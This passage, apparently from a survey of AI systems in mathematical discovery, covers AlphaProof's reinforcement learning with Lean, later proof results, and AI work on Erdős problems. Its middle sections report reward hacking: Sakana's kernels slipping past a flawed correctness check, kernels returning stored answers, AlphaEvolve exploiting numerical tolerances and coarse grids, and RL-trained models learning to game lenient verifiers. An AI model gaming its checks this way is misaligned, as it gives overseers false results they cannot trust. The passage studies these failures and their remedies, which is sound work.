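On the second autocorrelation problem, where TTT-Discover had failed, EinsteinArena's agents reached 0.961206, just above AlphaEvolve's 0.961021. One participant recounts in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) that a person directing a team of agents needed only a few days to beat AlphaEvolve on this problem. The developers of another system, ImprovEvolve, reported a higher bound of 0.962580, but they had not published the function as of Together AI's listing, so nobody else could run the simple check that makes these problems attractive.

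Publishing a construction creates a different difficulty, because later systems can start from it. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works. In one minimum overlap run, the system searched for the list of heights in Together AI's repository. A bound from such a run may still be correct and new, but most of the credit could belong to the function the run started from.

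All these methods depend on graded scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with right-or-wrong rewards as the most important direction for future work. Mathematical proof is the most important example, since a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues have since proposed a form of test-time training for problems with such rewards in *Test-Time Self-Distillation*.

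## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning against a proof checker

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learns to write proofs by RL, with the proof checker Lean as its verifier.

Lean can supply an automatic reward even for a claim about infinitely many cases, such as that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. A program can use Lean to score an attempted proof as mechanically as it scores a finished game of chess, and nobody needs to know a proof beforehand.

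### A proof as a series of moves

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that each advance the proof by one step. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the goals still to prove. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turn this into a single-player game in which the display is the position and a tactic is a move. The game ends when no goals remain or time runs out.

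A proof of the claim about primes can start with a tactic that defines p as the smallest factor, other than 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two goals then remain: that p is prime, and that p is larger than n. The second holds because every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal in two, only the longer branch counts toward the total. If one branch takes three more tactics and the other five, the total is −6, including the tactic that made the split. Two branches of four tactics each would give −5, so the rule favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

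AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter neural network takes in the current proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero runs the suggested tactics in Lean, discards those that cause errors and concentrates on the promising lines. When several goals must all be proved, the search works first on the one that appears hardest.

To work on each of these goals separately, the program temporarily fills in the others with a placeholder that Lean accepts without proof. If a placeholder could remain in the finished proof, it would be an obvious route to reward hacking, so a separate, final run of Lean checks the complete file and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

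### Eighty million statements to prove or refute

The network first learned by next-token prediction from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then by imitating about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, the human-written Lean library. The next stage, RL, required many different problems. A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a prover soon has nothing left to learn from the same theorem. People had written relatively few problems in Lean.

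Hubert and colleagues therefore used AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language, a process called autoformalization. They trained a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to do this, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model translated about 1 million problems, each in many different ways, into 80 million Lean statements.

Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, experts accepted 60% of the translations overall but only a third of those in combinatorics. AlphaProof can still learn from a wrong translation. Suppose the problem is to prove that n² > n for every whole number n above 1, and the translation leaves out "above 1". The Lean statement is now false, since it fails for n = 0, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving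 it. The program chooses at random whether each attempt aims for a proof or a disproof, and it rewards success at either.

The program selects statements more often if they are new or if AlphaProof solves them only some of the time, and less often if AlphaProof always or never solves them. It gives more search time, up to a limit, to statements that AlphaProof has recently failed to solve.

The network then learns to predict the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that the search found, and learns nothing from failed attempts. This resembles the rejection fine-tuning that taught Abdulsalam and colleagues' model many invalid shortcuts. But Lean checks every step, so a successful proof may contain detours but no invalid steps for training to reinforce. The search also finds proofs that the network's first suggestions would have missed, and training on these proofs improves its suggestions.

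RL took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips. Producing the translations took about 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search each, a level that earlier versions didn't reach with vastly more search. RL therefore achieved gains that extra search alone did not, at least within the range of budgets that Hubert and colleagues tested.

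### Learning from variants of the target

AlphaProof learns only from successes, so it learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. Unlike TTT-Discover, it has no graded scores to learn from, so it changes the set of problems instead.

For each hard target, Gemini writes related Lean statements, called variants, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. These include special cases, generalizations, lemmas that might help, and analogous problems. For example, a variant of an inequality in three variables might set two of them equal. A separate program makes small, systematic changes to the target's assumptions and conclusion. The most promising variants become starting points for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until the target has hundreds of thousands of variants.

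A copy of the trained network then trains with the usual RL loop on the variants and the target together. It proves or refutes some of the easier variants, learns from those results, and can then solve harder ones. The program keeps trying the target until it finds a proof.

AlphaProof can receive zero reward on the target problem for most of this process and still learn, because solving variants updates its weights. This works only if AlphaProof can already solve some of the variants and what it learns from them helps with the target. A variant that is easy only because it leaves out the real difficulty may teach the network little of use.

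Hubert and colleagues compared this test-time RL with search alone on 258 past IMO problems and 189 from the Putnam, a US competition for undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search alone | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
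| Test-time RL | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The full test-time run solved about 150 of the IMO problems, compared with about 113 for the longer search, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. Search alone had gained 10 percentage points on the IMO problems when given 360 times as much computation, so a longer search would presumably have solved some of the extra problems too. Test-time RL keeps finding proofs well beyond a 12-hour search, but without a search that uses as much computation, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning.

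With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. In 2025, according to He, DeepMind's systems scored 35 points, enough for gold.

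Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of test-time RL. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

People prepared the problems but did not help with the proofs. Hubert and colleagues froze the main training and the settings before the contest. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved, so the human translations may not have been essential to its score.

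Some problems, such as finding all the functions with a certain property, required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, then marked the proofs by the contest's rules and gave them full points.

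### Credit for single verified steps

A pass/fail reward discards much of what Lean reports. A 30-step proof with one mistake in its last step scores zero, the same as an attempt that fails at the first step, even though Lean accepted the first 29 steps and marked where the proof failed.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used those marks as rewards to train language models with 7 billion weights that write a whole proof at once. Every tactic in a successful proof earns 1. In a failed proof, each valid tactic before the first error earns −0.05, and everything from the first error on earns −0.1. The program subtracts the group's average pass rate from each reward and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so largely decides what the step will do.

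If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25. The extra term is then +0.75 for tactics in the successful proof, −0.30 for valid tactics in failed ones and −0.35 for faulty tactics. If every attempt fails, valid tactics get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1, so the rule discourages faulty tactics twice as strongly. Ordinary GRPO would give no learning signal for such a group.

Penalizing some valid steps makes sense because Lean accepts any legal tactic, including one that brings the proof no closer to its goal. A model rewarded only for legal tactics could score points without proving anything. When Kim and Yun removed the pass/fail reward and kept only the step rewards, training levelled off early.

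The table gives the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on two benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before this RL | Pass/fail reward | Pass/fail and step rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

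The gains over pass/fail RL are small, at most 1.3 points, and one of the four comparisons shows no gain. These models could already solve many of the problems, so the benchmarks don't show whether step rewards would help with theorems a model never proves.

The time limit for checking also affected the reward. With 5 seconds per proof, Lean often ran out of time even on fairly simple proofs, and the models learned least. A limit of 15 seconds worked best overall and sometimes beat 30 seconds. Kim and Yun suggest that the 15-second limit steers training towards concise proofs.

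### Axiom's open problems

AlphaProof's published tests used competition problems that people had already solved. Other systems have since used Lean on open questions. The best agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) resolved nine Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs with a language model and checking them in Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems, but it cost more to run on the hardest ones.

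Axiom, a start-up founded by Carina Hong, has built AxiomProver, a system for the same kind of work. According to The Biggish's *Axiom's AI solves four unsolved math problems, turns conjectures into theorems*, the system's results include proofs of Fel's conjecture, which involves formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan's notebooks, and of a five-year-old conjecture by Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron.

AxiomProver proved the main new theorem in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) given only its statement in ordinary language. The theorem concerns a weakened form of regularity, a property of primes that Ernst Kummer used in his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) reports another theorem that the system proved from an ordinary-language statement.

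*ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) presents a third result, which is conditional on the abc conjecture, a well-known open problem about sums of whole numbers. AxiomProver was allowed to use the conjecture and a published proposition without proving them. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from these assumptions, but not that the abc conjecture is true.

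In each case, AxiomProver wrote one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) confirmed that the proof compiled, had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. An Axiom tool also checked that it proved the statement in the first file. The formal proof was slightly stronger than the requested lemma because it did not use one of the supplied assumptions.

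Since AxiomProver also wrote the formal statement, a person still has to compare that statement with the original. The authors wrote the explanations themselves, and two of the papers note that the machine's proofs look quite different from the published arguments. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, May 2026) reported that journals had begun to accept such papers. Referees can judge whether a theorem is new and interesting, which Lean doesn't check.

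These files make the proofs easy to recheck, but they don't show how Axiom trained the system, how many attempts each proof took or how much RL contributed.

### A prime-gap bound with a partial certificate

People contributed much more to Axiom's bound on prime gaps. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. By 2014, mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. No one improved that bound until August 2026, when Julia Stadlmann reduced it to 240. In September, Charton, Hong and colleagues lowered it to 212 in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*.

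Their proof uses a pattern of 45 whole numbers whose largest and smallest numbers differ by 212. They show that for infinitely many n, adding n to every number in the pattern produces at least two primes, which therefore differ by at most 212. To prove this, they needed parameters that satisfy many inequalities and make a certain ratio exceed 4. Extensive computer experiments produced suitable parameters, and exact arithmetic with fractions gave a ratio of about 4.0044.

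Charton and colleagues credit the analytic ideas to Stadlmann. They sharpened parts of her argument and optimized the numbers, a task with a graded score rather than the pass/fail result of a proof. According to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, AxiomProver's disclosed role was to generate a Lean certificate. The certificate covers only part of the proof because it assumes the main analytic estimates and the separately checked calculation of the ratio.

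OpenAI proved a lower bound, 186, in a paper dated 30 August that attributes the proof to its model GPT-6 Astra. He's survey credits Axiom with a bound below 200, but Axiom's own paper gives 212.

In a separate project, Axiom formalized the older bound of 246, which people had already proved. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues divided the known argument into definitions and lemmas, and AxiomProver then wrote the Lean proofs (*Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*).

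### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about how unique factorization fails in certain number systems. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. This is no longer true if one also allows numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. For example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Number systems built this way from the square root of a negative number belong to the imaginary quadratic fields. Each field has a class group, a finite structure that measures how badly unique factorization fails.

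The theorem concerns the 5-torsion subgroup of the class group, which consists of the elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. Its size is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that its average size over all imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2. If only the sizes 1 and 5 occurred, the subgroup would have size 5 for a quarter of the fields.

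Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even shown that the average is finite, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains. The best earlier result, from 2000, showed only that the total over fields up to size X is at most roughly X^(5/4), whereas a finite average requires a total proportional to X. The new 191-page paper proves that the average is exactly 2.

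A 70-page companion paper puts an upper bound on the average squared size of the 3-torsion subgroup in class groups of quadratic fields. This bound implies that a positive share of quadratic fields have class groups whose size is divisible by 3. The average size alone doesn't imply this, because a vanishing share of fields with enormous subgroups could account for all the 3-torsion.

*DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the arguments to Cogentic, DeepMind's system of cooperating AI agents. Cogentic and a second system, Aletheia2, ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. According to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), Google had released six other papers a week earlier, which Cogentic produced from the problem statements without any mathematician's involvement.

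These accounts name the agents and the underlying model but do not describe any RL on the conjecture itself. If the model's weights did not change during the work, RL could have contributed only through Gemini 4's earlier training.

Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, and the proofs passed without added axioms. With added axioms, an author could simply assume the hardest step, and the kernel would accept everything that followed from it. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) noted that the Lean code was not yet public, so outside mathematicians could read the 261 pages of argument but could not rerun the check or compare the formal statements with the conjecture.

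## The AI CUDA Engineer: a record produced by a faulty test

Most automatic scores are easier to fool than a proof checker. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, an outside user found that some of these programs had passed the correctness check because of a flaw in the company's testing code. The system searched with frozen language models and used no RL, but RL with the same test would have rewarded the same faulty programs.

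### The announcement and the correction

The AI CUDA Engineer translates code written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. It then improves each kernel by a search much like AlphaEvolve's, as Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. Four language models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, receive up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose new ones. The system compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and, if the two agree within a tolerance, measures the kernel's speed.

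The team tried 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public set of neural-network operations. On 186 of them, they reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. They also reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for some operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix and a fused 3D convolution. They released more than 17,000 kernels that they called verified. News coverage focused on the largest speed-ups, as in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

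Other people then ran the kernels and could not confirm the gains. On 22 February, two days after the paper's date, the company thanked a reader called main_horse for identifying the problem, in a post preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. The search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that, in a number of cases, let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to marking one's own homework. A kernel that avoids the check can skip most of the calculation, so it easily runs faster than one that does all of it.

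### What remained of the results

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded nearly 90 tasks that could give a misleading result, the average fell to 1.49 times.

The excluded tasks include examples of both operations that the February paper singled out. One is multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Such a matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. The PyTorch code for the task was needlessly slow because it did not use this shortcut, and a correct new kernel that did was 51 times faster.

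The convolution task includes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. In this task the list has only one entry, so its share is always 1. A kernel that hard-coded this 1 ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its output is correct for this task, but it would be useless for a softmax over several numbers. Neither kernel had to bypass the correctness check, so fixing the February flaw would not have removed either result.

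Before the exclusions, the revised system also seemed to far outperform Kevin-32B, a model that another group had trained with RL to write kernels. Lange and colleagues found that the speed-ups behind this result came largely from loopholes in the tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether search or RL is better at writing kernels.

The team also built a stricter benchmark, which varies the inputs and their sizes. The system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark. Some lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used, but a kernel for a more complex network kept it.

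*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the kernels that Sakana had published for 59 tasks. For each task, a language model checked the supposedly correct kernels, starting with the fastest and moving to the next if it rejected one. It checked 450 kernels and accepted 52, which had an average speed-up of 1.13 times by Sakana's own timings. Some of the rejected kernels only called PyTorch's existing routines, which is legitimate code but not a new kernel. The 59 tasks are a selection, so this average isn't directly comparable with the February figures, but it is far below 50.

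### Why the best score is the most suspect

The first section showed that producing more candidates does not change the share of accepted candidates that are correct. But if a system keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, producing more can make the result less reliable.

Suppose that no correct kernel for some task can run more than 3 times faster than PyTorch, but that 1 candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the test and is measured as 50 times faster. The highest speed-up measured among N candidates is then false if at least one of them triggers the flaw, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^N.

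| Candidates (N) | Chance that the best one is false |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A developer who tries the test on 10 candidates will probably see nothing wrong with it, but using it on 10,000 will almost certainly produce a false record.

Raising the required speed-up also increases the share of false results among the candidates that pass. A run of 100,000 candidates would contain about 100 false ones. If 10,000 genuine kernels exceed a speed-up of 1.5, 1,000 exceed 2 and 10 exceed 2.9, then false candidates make up about 1% of those above 1.5, 9% of those above 2, 91% of those above 2.9 and all of those above 3.

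The example assumes that false candidates outscore genuine ones. This is common in practice, because a false candidate can get any score the scoring program allows, however hard the task is.

Search and training then spread the exploit. An evolutionary search uses high-scoring programs as parents, and the 2026 kernel study found that once an agent had exploited a loophole, its later attempts tended to do so too. In RL, GRPO strongly reinforces a single attempt that far outscores the rest of its group. If that attempt got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, the next group is more likely to contain attempts that do the same.

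The same study measured the effect on its own agents, which used frozen models. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, the average speed-up fell from 5.34 times to 2.85 times when the team removed suspect kernels. Some kernels ignored their input and returned a stored answer. GPT-5.2 produced far more of these than the weaker models did, probably because working out a constant that will pass takes some skill.

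### Loopholes in mathematical scores

In the 67-problem study of mathematics, AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited the scoring code instead of solving the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this a "cheating phenomenon".

Numerical tolerance was one cause. Terence Tao, in *math discovery at scale* (2025), gives the example of polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. If the tolerance is a billionth and five points all lie within a billionth of one another, the distances between them differ by less than the tolerance, so the verifier treats them as equal. The points pass the test but provide no information about the geometric question.

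Coarse grids cause a different error. Some problems require a function never to be negative, but a program may test this only at a grid of points. For example, f(x) = (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5) passes a test at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, because it is zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at the other nine points. Yet f(0.45) is −0.0025. If a dip below zero improves the score, the search will tend to put one between the grid points, where the test misses it.

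A loosely stated problem can have a trivial solution even when the arithmetic is exact. One KernelBench task takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself, and applies a function that turns 0 into 0. The answer is always zero, so a kernel that only writes zeros is correct. The 2026 kernel study dropped the task after its models repeatedly found this solution.

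### Training against a flawed verifier

In these cases, models with fixed weights came across the loopholes during a search. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested whether RL can teach a model to use a loophole. Their tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". They trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model, changing only the verifier.

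The lenient verifier checked that an answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed. The strict verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking, so a real rule still worked but a list of names didn't.

With the lenient verifier, a model's reward and its score under the strict check rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The shortcut therefore seems to have replaced further learning without erasing what the model had already learned.

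Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to finished models. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The models trained without this kind of RL took none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because we can only guess at some of OpenAI's training methods and because two RL-trained Olmo models also took no shortcuts. A version of the larger Olmo model with more RL training took 13.

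In a different experiment, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true reward directly, using small access-control programs that allow or block a request based on ten features. A model with 4 billion weights had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it, and a computer could work out the correct explanation for all 124,416 possible requests. One flawed verifier rewarded any list of features that was enough to settle the decision, even if the list also included unnecessary ones.

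After 150 steps of training on this verifier, the model received a score of 0.940 from it, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its lists, and in one case it named eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

Before training, the team had measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it ranks the worse of two answers higher. This was 21% for the verifier that ignored padding and 50% for one that checked only whether the model's "allow" or "block" answer was correct. The second verifier still did less harm, because it soon gave nearly every attempt full marks. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The padding result recurred in most of the team's repeat runs, but its size varied.

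A test that accepts some wrong programs doesn't always mislead training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred tests per task. The original tests overstated the model's success by 8 points. But after 400 training steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and false acceptances had not become more common. About half of the falsely accepted programs had real bugs, and most of the rest were disputable. The model had already made the same mistakes before this training.

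In Helff and colleagues' experiment, one trick worked on every task, so the model could learn through RL to use it generally. Zhang's wrong programs each suited only one task and received no more reward than a correct program would have. That probably explains much of the difference, although Zhang's model was also small and was trained only briefly.

### Remedies and what they miss

Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance that let crowded points pass as a polygon. When exact values are impractical, a program can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, x − 0.4 lies between 0 and 0.1, and x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0. The range for their product, f, is therefore −0.01 to 0, so the program cannot certify that f is never negative and rejects it.

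This method can also reject a valid solution. Adding 0.005 to f makes it positive everywhere, but the computed range is then −0.005 to 0.005, so the program has to split the stretch into smaller pieces to confirm that the function is positive. Neither kind of arithmetic helps if the formula measures the wrong thing. Lean has the same problem when a formal statement differs from the intended one. CUDA kernels also round numbers by design, so their tests must allow some tolerance.

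Checking code written by someone else and run separately from the search would probably have exposed Sakana's memory flaw, since it would be unlikely to have the same bug. It would not have helped with the diagonal matrix, where the problem was the original PyTorch program. A separate check can also be part of the reward. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write integration problems that another model would fail to solve. Rewarding failure alone can give full marks to an invalid problem, so they gave a reward only if exact algebra confirmed the proposed answer. A solver trained on these problems got 51.0% of competition integrals right at the first attempt, compared with 30.5% for a method without this check.

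Running a kernel on other hardware, or several times on the same machine, catches results that depend on whatever happens to be in memory. Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, found one that read beyond its allotted memory, where the contents change from run to run. A check that required identical output on every run exposed the fault. But a kernel that makes the same mistake every time, on every machine, passes these checks.

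Hidden tests catch programs that are fitted to known inputs. They stop being useful for this if the search keeps receiving their results, because it can then select programs that fit the hidden tests too. No hidden input would catch the kernel that writes zeros, since zero is the correct output for every input.

Known limits can expose a false result even if no one has guessed the trick behind it. If a kernel has to read 3 billion bytes and the chip's memory delivers at most 3 trillion bytes a second, the kernel cannot finish in less than a millisecond. The 2026 kernel study rejected anything more than 10% faster than such a limit, but this caught few of the faulty kernels because most were not that fast. Similarly, in mathematics, any claimed upper bound on the minimum overlap problem below the proven lower bound of 0.379005 must be wrong, but a false bound of 0.3800 would still look like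 a plausible record.

A person can also read the winning solution, as the contest organizers did with TTT-Discover's kernels. This is the best defence against tricks that nobody anticipated, but it is slow, and a reader can miss a subtle error. Language models read faster but make more mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned three models to spot different kinds of faulty kernel, and the models judged 73% to 82% of the examples correctly.

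Such a reviewer is especially risky as a source of reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics and found that an independent judge's scores fell steeply towards the end of training, which showed that the model had learned to exploit its verifier. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes attempts to combine several imperfect reviewers or to harden them against known attacks, and concludes that any single learned check is open to attack. Telling the model not to cheat does not reliably prevent it. When the 2026 kernel study gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, the number of attempts flagged for cheating fell in two set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

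## The Erdős problems: checking that an answer is new

Even a flawless verifier can accept a solution that adds nothing to mathematics, because the solution may already be published or may answer a question that nobody meant to ask. Both happened repeatedly when people used AI systems to work on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996.

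### What "open" means

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the website erdosproblems.com in early 2023 to track which of these questions people had solved. Erdős often stated problems ambiguously, so Bloom also had to settle on the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Every problem has its own page with a status and, since August 2025, a comment thread.

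A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that the status means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this status.

Earlier that autumn, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. In October, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this was a misrepresentation.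 GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still useful, because a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, so a keyword search misses it. But people had already done the mathematics, in some cases decades earlier.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

Two months later, from 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then marked open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia is built on the language model Gemini Deep Think and writes proofs in ordinary language. Its verifier, also a language model, discarded most of the answers before anyone read them.

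| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems marked open | 700 | |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 488 problems without a promising answer |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 | 12 ambiguous cases |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 137 with fundamental flaws |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 50 that answered some other question |
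| Apparently new | 4 | 9 with a solution already in print |

Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they worked quickly and cut the pool to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined in detail.

Aletheia's verifier accepted many wrong answers, as one would expect from a language model. But even a proof checker that never made a mistake would have accepted all 63 correct answers, 59 of which were not new solutions to the problem Erdős had in mind.

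Many of the 50 misdirected answers arose because nobody had told Aletheia about conventions that Bloom's site explains. For example, the convolution f∗g of two functions on the positive whole numbers can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or over all pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1, the first version gives 5 for n = 6 and the second gives 4. A theorem about one version can be trivial for the other. In other cases, the error was in the original source. Aletheia, for instance, correctly solved problem 75 as the site stated it, but the site had accurately copied a paper in which Erdős misstated the problem.

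Aletheia found five of the nine already published answers in the literature. As far as the team could tell from its written reasoning, it worked out the other four independently, and people then found earlier solutions. The slowest step was checking for earlier solutions and whether an answer addressed the intended problem. At one point, nine solutions appeared to be new. Earlier work in the literature, rather than errors in the proofs, reduced that number during the team's own search, again when they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after they published the paper.

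The four that remain are complete solutions to problems 652 and 1051 and partial solutions to 654 and 1040. Feng and colleagues judge that none of them would make a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They make a mild exception for the solution to 1051, which mathematicians and AI systems later generalized in a paper. Four of five mathematicians accepted the original proof of 1051, but the fifth objected to a step that Aletheia had justified as "standard". The team used the proof from a second run instead.

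Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include both new proofs and solutions found in the existing literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

### The solutions of 2026

On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that a language model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the Erdős problems site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price kept trying, and by 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, a question about divisibility.

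GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Humans contributed mainly by choosing the problem and prompting. Barreto and Price had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a user who had often found earlier papers behind supposed AI solutions found none for this one.

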